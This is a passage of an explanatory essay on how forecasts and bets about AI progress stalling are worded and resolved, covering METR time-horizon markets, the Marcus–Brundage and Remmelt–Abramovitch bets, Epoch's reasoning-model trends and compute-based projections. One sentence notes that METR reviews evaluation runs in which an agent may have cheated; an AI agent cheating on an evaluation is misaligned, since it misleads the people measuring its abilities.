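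The look-back rule also needed a date for each model, and here the choice changes the answer. After GPT-5, the next qualifying model had to arrive by 7 December. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max appeared in time, but METR put its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. For a model released in late November, the record six months earlier was o3's 92 minutes, so it needed 184 minutes and had only 162. (METR nevertheless described the result as on-trend, because it was comparing the model with a longer trend.)

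Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. METR published its estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes, easily enough to qualify, on 19 December. The gap after GPT-5 was 109 days by release date and 134 days by METR's publication date, so there was a four-month drought only by the second count.

The ruling referred to models "released", which favours the release date. But plex had also said that the market might resolve early if someone checked the data and found a four-month run, and anyone checking on 8 December would have found one. A YES resolution that day would have looked wrong eleven days later, because of a model that customers had been using for two weeks.

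Delays like this are normal. METR says that an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because people review runs in which the agent may have cheated, and that it may skip a model entirely. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which Mactuary had called the best hope for the next doubling, did not get its figure until 3 February 2026, after the market's deadline. A rule based on release dates therefore also needs a limit on how long to wait for late measurements.

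In January 2026, METR also revised its old estimates, raising o3 from 94 minutes to 121 and GPT-5 from 138 to 214. The starting figures here differ by a minute or two from the ones it first published. With the new figures, the same 113 days contain 0.82 doublings, or one every 137 days, so the answer is no longer YES on the growth-rate reading. The look-back answer doesn't change, because GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both still more than double the earlier records.

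| How to decide | What it compares | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate, original figures | o3 to GPT-5, 197 days per doubling | YES |
| Growth rate, revised figures | o3 to GPT-5, 137 days per doubling | NO |
| Look-back, by release date | 109 days from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 | NO |
| Look-back, by publication date | 134 days from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 | YES |

All four answers also treat METR's best guesses as exact. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* quotes a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the low end would not have met the 184-minute requirement. A doubling time calculated from two such estimates mostly reflects noise. Even so, after Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1 hour 53 minutes in the autumn, a reader of tdko's thread concluded that the faster exponential some people had expected from reasoning models "did not hold up". Opus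 4.5, with a best guess of around 4 hours 49 minutes, came out within about two months.

A later market, Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon*, did better by stating a method. Its creator would calculate the doubling time from models released in a twelve-month period that set records on release. With Opus 4.6 as the latest record-holder, this method used seven models and gave a doubling time of 3.7 months. But one trader pointed out that the result for 2026 would be very sensitive to the highest value from 2025, and that METR had just raised its late-2025 values, which would make later growth look slower. The trader also worked out that a three-month doubling time would require a time horizon of about 85 hours by late November 2026, which is four doublings of Opus 4.5's revised 320 minutes. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the formula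 might need values that METR could not measure reliably.

### Was the remark about pretraining evidence about language models?

Traders on Isaac King's Manifold market about whether large language models can reach AGI had a different dispute. They disagreed about whether Sutskever's remark that gains from pretraining had plateaued was evidence about language models at all.

Sutskever's concession was some evidence, because Obsolete calls him perhaps the most influential proponent of scaling. How much it should move the price depends on what counts as a "large language model". If the term covers only models that owe nearly everything to pretraining, a plateau in pretraining is close to decisive. Most people also use the term for pretrained models that developers then improve with reinforcement learning, and in that sense a plateau closes one route to AGI but leaves others open.

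The word "can" also makes a NO hard to establish. One AGI that everyone accepts as a language model would be enough for a YES, but a NO would require showing that no future language model could be an AGI, and failures before a given date can't show that.

Marcus noticed a version of this problem when Scott Alexander, a blogger, offered him five bets about AI. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus objected that the phrase "deep learning based model" in one bet could mean a pure deep-learning system or a hybrid in which deep learning was one of a dozen mechanisms, so it was not clear that the bet excluded anything serious. Another bet depended on whether the first AGI would be a "descendant" of GPT-3. Marcus imagined a system that was half language model and half symbolic, and thought its champions might be tempted to call it a descendant anyway. These objections are fair, and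 they apply equally to "neurosymbolic", a term he later used broadly enough to include DeepSeek's R1.

### A bet on revenue by someone who expected an investment crash

Remmelt, who campaigns to restrict AI companies and goes by one name online, started with the odds and looked for a definition afterwards. In *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds* (2025), he offered to bet on an AI market crash and asked readers how to define one. Would it be a 40% slump in venture investment in AI start-ups, a 30% slump in subscriptions, data-centre companies unable to cover their debts, or just a majority vote? One reader replied that naming odds without a threshold seemed "a bit, um, confused". (Even the odds were slightly off. He offered $3,125 against $25,000, which is 1:8.)

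Readers also asked whether it would count as an AI crash if tariffs or a recession brought down the whole economy. One suggested comparing investment in AI with investment elsewhere. Remmelt declined because he wanted to fund campaigners when AI companies were weak, whatever the reason. That made sense for his purpose, but anyone testing whether the business of AI was unsound would need the comparison. Manifold's *AI bubble pops in 2026* takes the opposite approach and resolves NO if a crash has an unrelated cause, unless the media explicitly tie it to worries about an AI bubble. The hardest judgement, what caused the crash, is therefore left to journalists who have never seen the question.

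The forecaster and trader Marcus Abramovitch (no relation to Gary Marcus's side of this argument) took up the offer on revised terms. Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, announced that Abramovitch would pay $25,000 if there was a crash by the end of 2026, and that Remmelt would pay $5,000 if there wasn't. A crash meant at least two of the following:

- OpenAI's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
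- Anthropic's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

These criteria are much clearer than anything in the wall markets. A clairvoyant could settle them from company accounts and press reports. But Remmelt thought the most likely crash was in investment, with subscription revenue mostly holding up. A reader, Emre Kaplan, immediately noticed that such a crash would not meet the criteria, because they implied that the AI companies' revenues would at least halve.

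The two men had tried to find a measure based on investment. Remmelt wanted to use venture-capital activity in AI. Abramovitch worried that interest rates, tariffs or the broader market could drive that figure, and that one huge funding round for an unrelated company, such as SpaceX, could swamp it. OpenAI or Anthropic could cross a threshold on the size of its next round merely by deciding to raise a little extra. Remmelt thought a fall in Anthropic's valuation might never show up, because its executives would resist selling shares at a lower price for as long as they could. Abramovitch suggested the share of AI companies among the start-ups backed by Y Combinator, but Remmelt thought Y Combinator was at the centre of the enthusiasm and would be the last place to lose it. They settled on revenue because it was public and hard to dispute.

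Remmelt's probabilities show how far the criteria had moved from his belief. He had earlier guessed a 40% chance of a crash that year, without precise criteria, and said he would lower it once specific measures applied. When the bet began he gave himself about a one-in-four chance of winning, which made the bet worth $2,500 to him on average:

$$0.25 \times 25{,}000 - 0.75 \times 5{,}000 = 2{,}500$$

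Eleven days later he put his chance of winning at about one in eight, which turned the bet into an expected loss of $1,250. He still thought a crash was fairly likely, but no longer thought that so many paying customers would disappear.

The bet was over long before its end date. OpenAI's revenue for 2025 was about $13.1 billion, eight times the threshold, and by early 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had probably passed the threshold for 2026 as well. Nvidia alone could not produce a crash under the terms. Abramovitch asked Remmelt for payment with most of 2026 still to run. He had clearly won. But he could have won in exactly the same way if investors had stopped funding AI companies the next morning, so the result is hardly evidence against the crash that Remmelt had in mind. (Remmelt also expected a crash by 2029, three years after the bet's deadline.)

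Abramovitch had argued that larger stakes force people to be at least a little more serious. That is plausible, and the two bettors did think carefully about their measures. But the stakes also made them want criteria that neither could dispute, so the bet reflected their disagreement less closely.

### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Gary Marcus made a rather different bet on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI systems can perform at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks are:

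1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by working with a non-expert.
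7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, on the same condition.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, on the same condition.
10. Convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that software can check.

This bet is almost purely an outcome claim. Any kind of AI system counts, so neither side can use a paradigm shift as an excuse for losing. The terms allow some tailoring, but not a separate, unrelated system for each of the ten tasks. They exclude physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the result would not depend on unpredictable advances in hardware. Because any method is allowed, Marcus could lose to the kind of neurosymbolic system he recommends. The bet therefore doesn't test his 2022 claim about deep learning, and it shouldn't, since that is a separate question.

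The bet doesn't quite test for a stall either, because it sets a level for AI to reach rather than a rate of progress. If AI could do none of the tasks at the start and seven at the end, Marcus would win despite three years of rapid progress.

Some of the wording is careful. The bettors clarified that obituaries should match those in the New York Times in length and quality, and that gluing together existing code libraries doesn't count as writing code. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof task, they replaced "arbitrary" proofs with a test on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, all of which the system must get right. (They left the limit on background reading for each paper as "TBA".)

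But only seven of the ten tasks are outside numbers 7 to 9, so Brundage needs at least one Pulitzer-calibre book, Oscar-calibre screenplay or Nobel-calibre discovery to reach eight. These are by far the hardest to judge, and the bettors left them to a panel, chosen by mutual agreement, with broad discretion and months to decide if it needs them. The judges must also decide what was feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of computation and ten person-weeks of effort per task, even if nobody had tried it. That protects Brundage from losing merely because a task had no commercial value. It also means that someone who knew everything that had happened might still not know who won.

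Marcus donates $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if Marcus loses, and Brundage donates $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if Brundage loses, so Brundage would need to be about 91% confident of winning to think the odds fair. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. However, both men pledged to donate their sums whoever won, so the outcome only decides who picks the charity.

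The bet still has a year to run. In September, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that machines still struggled with many things smart people can usually do, such as not making things up. He again mentioned Pulitzer-worthy novels as something the smartest people can write. Brundage could concede that point and still win with a scientific discovery.

### The faults

- The title and the rule ask about different things, such as deep learning and AI capabilities, or the rule runs backwards.
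- Words of degree such as "greatly", "significant" and "Pulitzer-calibre" have no threshold.
- Opinion decides the result, and the people whose opinion counts may not share the question's definitions.
- The author asks for a rate without giving a formula or fixing its start and end points.
- The terms don't specify whether a model counts from its release or from its measurement, or how long to wait for a late result.
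- Nothing specifies which figures to use if the source revises them, or what to do when its estimates are too uncertain or leave the range it can measure.
- The boundary of the object is unclear, as with "large language model" or "deep learning based".
- The author clarifies the rule after people have already traded on their own readings.
- The criteria are easy to check but measure something other than what one party expects, or the deadline falls years before that party's own forecast.
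- The threshold makes the result depend on the vaguest items in the list.

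## How do you say whether a prediction is about a method or about results?

The people who argued over "large language model" and "deep learning based" had all named the kind of system their forecast was about, but hadn't said how to recognise one. A prediction about results can fix this with a short phrase, such as "the best score by any AI system, whatever technique its developers used". Nobody then has to classify models by technique, so a paradigm shift cannot move a model in or out of the forecast.

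A prediction about a method needs a rule that someone with no stake in the forecast can use to decide whether each model counts as using that method. The rule can depend on what a model visibly does, such as writing out its reasoning before it answers, or on how its developer trained it, though outsiders often can't check the training. A list of named models is the easiest to apply, but it also needs a way to classify models released later.

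### Two trends on one index

The best worked example is from Epoch AI, which in September 2026 divided the models scored on its capabilities index, the ECI, into reasoning and non-reasoning models. It named seven reasoning models from the period up to GPT-4.5's release on 27 February 2025: o1-preview, o1-mini, o1, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Every other model up to and including GPT-4.5 counts as non-reasoning, and every later model counts as reasoning, so anyone could apply the rule using only a list of release dates.

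Within each group, Epoch kept the models that set a record for their group on release and fitted a straight line through their scores.

| | Non-reasoning models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| First record | GPT-4, March 2023: 126.2 | o1-mini, September 2024: 136.6 |
| Record on 27 February 2025 | GPT-4.5: 137.6 | o1: 142.7 |
| Latest record | GPT-4.5 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026: 162.5 |
| Records used | 10 | 13 |
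| Fitted trend | 6 points a year | 14 points a year |

One method can improve slowly while the frontier advances quickly. If the non-reasoning line had continued at its fitted pace until June 2026, it would have reached about 144, some 19 points below the actual record. Someone could have correctly predicted in 2024 both that non-reasoning models would improve much more slowly than their replacements and that AI progress would speed up.

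Progress can also slow without stalling. The record score for non-reasoning models rose by more than 11 points between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. When Reuters reported in November 2024 that gains from pretraining had plateaued, the record stood at 134.3, and GPT-4.5 beat it by 3.3 points about three months later. That gain is only weak evidence against the plateau, because the 90% intervals around the two scores overlap and the gain could have come from post-training, which developers of non-reasoning models also used.

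Progress was very uneven around the average of 6 points a year. The record rose by 0.3 points in the year from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, then by 11.1 in the following year, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, not far below the pace of the reasoning models. The flat first year may partly reflect measurement error, since Epoch's interval for GPT-4 runs from about 121 to 130. But a forecaster who writes "half the usual pace" for this method still needs to say whether that means half of 6 or half of 11.

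### A boundary drawn by date and one drawn by method

Epoch AI tested the split between reasoning and non-reasoning models before relying on it. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data and checked how well each predicted later data. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as fast.

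The fourth measure, an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each of its tasks and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on this kind of work. The test also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

Epoch AI also warns that the split is imperfect. Over the same few months, developers spent more computation on each answer, did more reinforcement learning and had models write out their reasoning. A forecaster who thinks one of these changes matters should base the split on it, and the choice will affect how some models are classified. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, can answer with or without extended reasoning, so it would need a separate score for each mode under a rule about visible reasoning but only one score under a rule about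 training.

The dates don't quite fit either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an earlier analysis, looked for a change in the rate of progress without sorting models by type. It found one in April 2024, but the first reasoning models came out that September. A LessWrong post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, reports the same problem with METR's data, where the faster trend begins in February or March 2024 and includes several models without built-in reasoning.

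Progress also sped up in the last year of the non-reasoning line, before o1. A method claim that attributes the whole difference between 6 and 14 points to reasoning therefore probably overstates its effect.

### When a method runs out of models

Epoch counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so no new model can join the non-reasoning group. This didn't affect Epoch's faster trend, which depends only on record-setting models, but it would make a forecast about the slower trend useless.

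Suppose that on 1 January 2025 a sceptic had predicted that the non-reasoning record would rise by fewer than 3 points during the year, half its fitted pace. The record at that point was 135.2, set by Gemini 2.0 Flash on 11 December. GPT-4.5 added 2.5 points in February, and then the method lost its subject. A judge could resolve the prediction in several ways:

| How the judge decides | Evidence | Did the method stall? |
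|---|---|---|
| By the level of the last member | 2.5 points in the year | Yes |
| By the pace up to the last member | 2.5 points in 78 days, or about 11.6 a year | No |
| By voiding the forecast | None | No result |
| By sorting later models individually | 3.9 points or more | No |

The last row is possible because developers kept making such models after Epoch stopped counting them. On 25 July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of the same Qwen3 model. The version labelled "Thinking" scored 144.8, and the one labelled "Instruct" scored 139.0, which would have been a new non-reasoning record. Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored 140.6 that month, four months before the company released a separate "Thinking" version. Counting the original K2 would raise the gain for the year to 5.4 points.

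Even Grok 3, which Marcus had used as evidence about scaling, falls on the reasoning side of Epoch's line, because Epoch dates it to April 2025.

Sorting models individually gets harder with time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant scored 143.6 in May 2026, almost exactly where the old non-reasoning line would have been. To count that score as evidence that the slower method had kept its pace all along, a judge would have to find out how much reasoning the model does before it answers, because "Instant" is only a product name.

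A method claim therefore needs a clause in case its subject disappears. The clause should define disappearance, for example as six months in which none of five named developers releases a qualifying model. It should then either void the forecast or have the judge use the last qualifying model. A forecaster who chooses the last model must also specify level or pace, since the two gave opposite answers above.

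Voiding the prediction is usually the better default. Developers can abandon a method because it stopped working, but also because something else gives more for the same money. Non-reasoning models, for example, were still improving when reasoning models overtook them. Judging by level would count every month after the abandonment as a month without progress, so the sceptic would win even though nobody was trying to improve the method.

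However, voiding removes some of the cases in which the sceptic was most right, because developers are likely to drop a method that really has stalled. A sceptic who expects that can forecast it separately, for example "by the end of 2027, none of these five companies will sell a non-reasoning model as its best". That forecast can still be judged if developers drop the method, because that is the outcome it predicts.

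Pretraining is different because newer models still use it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credited that model to years of research and large bets on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Forecasters can therefore still make predictions about pretraining, but the finished model's score no longer shows its effect separately. To test such a prediction, they would need the base model's loss or its test results before post-training, and developers often keep both private.

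### Asking two questions instead of one

A forecaster with views about both the method and the results can publish a pair of forecasts. The first is the chance that the method stalls, and the second is the chance that results stall if it does. Writing $M$ for a stall in the method and $R$ for a stall in results, the overall chance of an outcome stall is

$$P(R) = P(M)\,P(R \mid M) + P(\text{not } M)\,P(R \mid \text{not } M).$$

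The examples below leave out the last term, the usually small chance that results stall although the method doesn't.

The second forecast in the pair counts only if the method stalls. If a new method then takes over, the first forecast comes true and the second fails. The sceptic gets credit for seeing the limits of the old method and loses points for thinking that nothing would replace it, so nobody has to argue about which of the two the sceptic meant.

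Giving separate probabilities for a stall in the method and for a stall in results if the method stalls also shows disagreements that a single number would hide. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance that the method stalls and a 50% chance that results stall too if it does, while another gives 60% and 75%. Both arrive at 45% for an outcome stall, but the second is more confident in the method and less confident in a replacement. Evidence that larger training runs were still producing gains would lower the second forecaster's 45% more than the first's, because the first is nearly sure that the method will stall. If the evidence halved each forecaster's odds of a stall in the method, the first would drop to about 41% overall and the second to about 32%.

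### How long until the next paradigm?

The second number is harder to estimate. Scott Alexander, the blogger who once offered Marcus five bets, gives a way to start in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). Alexander is responding to people who say that language models can't become AGI, that AGI needs a new paradigm, and that it is therefore too far off to worry about. He accepts the first two steps for the sake of argument and disputes the third.

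He relies on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that things which have lasted a long time will probably last a long time more. If a method is $t$ years old, the chance that no successor appears within the next $x$ years is

$$P(\text{no successor within } x \text{ years}) = \frac{t}{t+x}.$$

The formula follows from assuming we are looking at the method at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The method has more than $x$ years left exactly when that fraction is below $t/(t+x)$, which has probability $t/(t+x)$.

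Alexander dates language models to the transformer of 2017, which makes them nine years old. The chance that they go another nine years without a successor is $9/18$, or 50%. The chance that they go another three is $9/12$, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of a successor by 2029. For deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance of a successor reaches 25% after about five years and 50% after sixteen.

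These figures can be used in a paired forecast. If a forecaster gives language models a 60% chance of stalling, and assumes that results will stall unless a successor arrives within three years, the probability of an outcome stall by this route is $0.6 \times 0.75$, or 45%.

The answer depends heavily on which past events count as paradigm shifts. Alexander's own list of landmarks continues after the transformer, with chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning at the time of use in 2024. Putting each date into the formula gives:

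| Most recent shift that counts | Age in 2026 | No successor within three years | Outcome stall, given a 60% chance that the method stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 84% | 51% |
| The transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 75% | 45% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 years | 57% | 34% |
| Reasoning at the time of use, 2024 | 2 years | 40% | 24% |

The right row depends on what the 60% was about. If it was about today's recipe of pretraining plus reasoning, a change as modest as the last one might be enough to keep results rising, so the bottom row fits best. If it was about language models with every possible improvement, the 75% fits better, but then 60% looks high for a three-year forecast, because all those improvements would have to fail as well. A forecaster who uses the narrow definition for the 60% and the broad one for the 75% will overstate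 the chance of an outcome stall.

The formula also uses a single data point, the age of the present method. One could instead use the gaps between landmarks, which are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years on Alexander's list, counting from the multi-layer perceptron (an early layered neural network) in 1967. Those gaps would suggest that the next shift is due almost at once, but they may be shrinking partly because he made the list in hindsight, and people remember more of the small steps from recent years than from the 1970s.

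Alexander considers the objection that easy discoveries come first, so the next one would take longer. He answers that the number of researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and that AI will add to it. He treats Lindy's Law as an upper bound on the wait.

A successor also has to become good enough to take over. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Alexander thinks that developers spent most of this time scaling up, and that they could now give a promising new method enormous computing power straight away. If a successor needed even one year to take over, it would have to arrive within two years rather than three. The chance that none arrives in that time is $9/11$, or 82%, which raises the 45% to 49%.

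Multiplying 60% by 75% also assumes that a stall doesn't change how soon a successor comes, which Alexander disputes in his second argument. He says laboratories have no reason to risk new paradigms while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, they would spend a few months trying the proposals they "already have lying around", and then progress would resume. On this view, the chance that results stall for three years after the method does is far below 75%. If that chance were 15%, the overall chance would be 60% times 15%, or 9%.

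The argument has one good precedent, since o1-preview and o1-mini had been out for two months when Reuters reported the plateau in pretraining. But the essay doesn't name any of the waiting proposals. And if laboratories avoid new paradigms while scaling works, they can't have tested these proposals at full size, so nobody knows whether any of them would work. More effort makes a quick replacement more likely than Lindy's Law implies, but "a few months" is a guess.

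Someone could at least test this guess. A forecaster who agrees with Alexander can predict that if the method stalls by a stated measure, the frontier will be rising at its former pace again within twelve months.

### Sorting the claims in a sceptic's forecast

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* was a reply to sceptics in general. One of the more careful sceptical forecasts is *A Bear Case*, which Thane Ruthenis posted on LessWrong in March 2025. Ruthenis thought that no known way of improving AI would reach AGI, but that someone would probably find a different approach in the 2030s. Unlike most people who predicted a stall, he made specific predictions and said what would cast doubt on them.

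| What Ruthenis predicted | Kind of claim | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 will improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4. | Either | Is "GPT-5" a much larger pretraining run or whatever OpenAI sells under that name? |
| Reinforcement learning will not generalise much beyond tasks with easily checked answers. | Method | How much is "meaningfully", and which tasks? |
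| The FrontierMath benchmark will probably be beaten by the end of 2025, but may last for years. | Outcome | What score counts as beating it? |
| The current paradigm will not produce AGI, broad agents or autonomous star engineers by the 2030s. | Method | When does a paradigm stop being the current one? |
| Reports that AI has produced innovations on its own will turn out to be misleading. | Outcome | Who decides, and how long after the report? |

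The GPT-5 prediction is the easiest to test, but the result depends on what the prediction is taken to be about. On the ECI, GPT-4.5 scored 11.4 points more than the original GPT-4, and GPT-5 scored 12.4 points more than GPT-4.5. GPT-5's gain was slightly larger, so as a prediction about the product, it was narrowly wrong. But Epoch also lists the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored only 121.9. Compared with that version, GPT-4.5 gained 15.7 points, which is more than GPT-5's gain, so Ruthenis was right.

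Ruthenis's prediction, read as a claim about pretraining, was never tested. He meant a series of ever larger models, with GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 at perhaps 1,000 and 10,000 times the scale. He also noticed that OpenAI seemed to be planning to use the name GPT-5 for a combination of its existing systems. GPT-5 probably took less training computation than GPT-4.5, so it was probably not the next model in that series. He had dismissed "meaningless benchmark jumps" in advance, so even a much larger gain on the ECI might not have persuaded him that he was wrong.

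His prediction about reinforcement learning has held up better. Epoch AI notes that the three measures showing acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically, and that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. This fits his prediction but doesn't confirm it, because Epoch had no comparable measure for tasks that are hard to check.

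The words "current paradigm" make the claim about the 2030s a claim about a method, even though it looks like one about outcomes, and they define that method very loosely. Ruthenis says the different approach might be "a slight tweak to the LLM architecture". If AGI arrived in 2028 from a slightly modified language model, he could say the tweak was the new approach and the old paradigm had failed as predicted. To rule this out, he would need to specify in advance how large a change makes a new paradigm.

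Ruthenis expected that longer chains of reasoning would not lead to "math being solved", and said that if they did, the rest of his predictions might be invalid. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath and had already helped solve long-standing problems in mathematics. This is strong evidence against his expectation. But because the forecast doesn't define "solved", a reader could reasonably say the condition has been met and Ruthenis could reasonably disagree.

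Even if everyone agreed that it had, "might invalidate" could mean either that the other predictions have failed, which would count against him, or that they no longer apply, which would leave him without a score, as a void clause would.

He deserves credit for including a condition that could plausibly come up before AGI. When a reader asked what observations would change his mind, he pointed to a separate list. The reader complained that items such as finishing a Pokémon game on the first attempt or solving coding were practically AGI already. Another reader defended the list, saying that people have often thought a task required general intelligence until a narrow program did it, as with chess. That defence is fair, but tests so close to AGI give little warning if the forecast is going wrong.

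Several readers gave the post's overall picture a probability of between 60% and 80%. One of them, at about 70%, added that the eventual breakthrough would not be neurosymbolic and could be decades away. Nobody can score those numbers, because the picture combines claims about methods with claims about results, and some of those claims have already turned out differently from others. Readers could have been right about one part and wrong about the other if they had given separate probabilities for the limits of the current recipe and for the arrival of something better.

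## How do you condition a stall forecast on compute, money and other inputs?

A forecast can specify whether it is about a method or about results and still not specify what would cause the stall. Progress can slow because developers stop increasing their inputs, or because each extra unit of input produces less progress than it used to. Suppose investors lose patience in 2027 and the laboratories have to train their next models with the same budgets as the year before. "AI progress will stall by 2028" might then come true whether the forecaster was a sceptic who thought more spending would achieve nothing or an enthusiast who thought it would have worked but nobody would pay for it.

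A conditional forecast separates a stall caused by falling returns from one caused by a shortage of inputs, because it counts only if a stated condition holds. For example, "If computing power keeps growing at its present rate, progress will stall anyway" is a claim about the returns to computing power. If a funding crisis slows that growth, the forecast is void, even if progress stalls. To write a good condition, a forecaster needs some idea of how much slowing to expect from the inputs alone.

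### A model in which progress follows computing power

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) worked out what would happen to METR's time horizon if growth in computing power, or compute, slowed. They use $Y$ for the time horizon, $C$ for training compute, and $E$ for experiment compute. $A$ measures the quality of the algorithms, and it doubles when developers learn to train the same model with half the compute.

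Their first assumption is that the time horizon depends only on training compute multiplied by algorithmic quality:

$$Y = F(AC)$$

They also assume that algorithms improve through experiments, and that improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Dividing both sides by $A$ shows that the growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. If experimental compute stayed fixed, $A$ would keep rising and its growth rate would keep falling. The growth rate is steady only when $E^{\lambda}$ rises exactly as fast as $A^{\beta}$. Writing $g$ for a growth rate, this means

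$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E.$$

Now let $\varepsilon$ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. The growth rate of the time horizon is then $\varepsilon(g_C + g_A)$. If developers keep splitting their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, $C$ and $E$ both grow at the rate of the total, $g$, and

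$$g_Y = \varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g.$$

From 2019 to 2025, both the time horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates. If the equation is right, $\varepsilon$ must have been constant too. As long as it stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. (These are logarithmic growth rates, so growth of twofold a year is half as fast as growth of fourfold a year.)

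Suppose the time horizon doubles every seven months, and then the growth rate of compute halves, which lengthens the doubling time to fourteen months. Over three years, the time horizon grows about 6-fold instead of 35-fold. A prediction of "less than tenfold in three years" would come true, even though each unit of compute yielded as much progress as before.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the claim that $\varepsilon$ is constant on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. On logarithmic axes, the plot of time horizon against training compute was close to a straight line, with a slope of about 0.45 for both families, so ten times the training compute multiplies the time horizon by a little under three. But the test covered only two families, most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks,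 and the line flattened somewhat at the top.

The test also can't show that compute causes the progress, because other models with a constant $\varepsilon$ would pass it too, as the paper acknowledges. The causal claim comes from the paper's assumptions. The most disputable one is that experimental compute, not researchers, limits algorithmic progress. That assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms so quickly that progress no longer depends on more hardware.

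Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute keeps growing at about its old pace until around 2028 and then slows. In their forecast, a time horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If the agent must succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. If the flattening at the top of the line is real, the delays grow again, and a time horizon of one week arrives seven years late instead of two.

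### Chip sales slowed and progress sped up

The world has since supplied a rough test. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold. In logarithms, that is a fall of almost exactly half:

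$$\frac{\ln 2.5}{\ln 6} \approx 0.51$$

The doubling time of METR's time horizon fell from seven months to between three and four and a half, depending on where the trend begins, even though chip sales were growing half as fast as before. A model that used chip sales as an input would have predicted a doubling time of nearly fourteen months. Because the time horizon was growing about twice as fast, each unit of growth in sales went with about four times as much growth in the time horizon as before.

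Part of the mismatch arises because the sixfold figure describes one exceptional year, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 chips after ChatGPT appeared, while the seven-month doubling time describes a six-year trend. Sales growth of 2.5-fold is slow compared with 2023, but it may not be slow compared with those six years as a whole.

Developers also train on all the chips they have, not only on this quarter's purchases. If chip sales had long grown sixfold a year and that growth then slowed abruptly to 2.5-fold, the total stock of computing power would still grow 3.9-fold in the first year after the slowdown, 2.9-fold in the second and 2.6-fold in the third. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the actual stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Once developers have bought chips, they also need time to install them, run experiments,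 and train and release a model. Whitfill and colleagues ignore these delays for simplicity, though they note that some delay is unavoidable.

Chip sales also cover far more than research at the leading laboratories, since most buyers are not trying to build a better frontier model and the laboratories use many of their own chips to serve customers. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. Both companies' spending grew faster than world chip sales, and a dollar usually buys more computing power each year. Growth in compute for frontier research may therefore not have slowed at all, which makes the last three years a weak test of the model.

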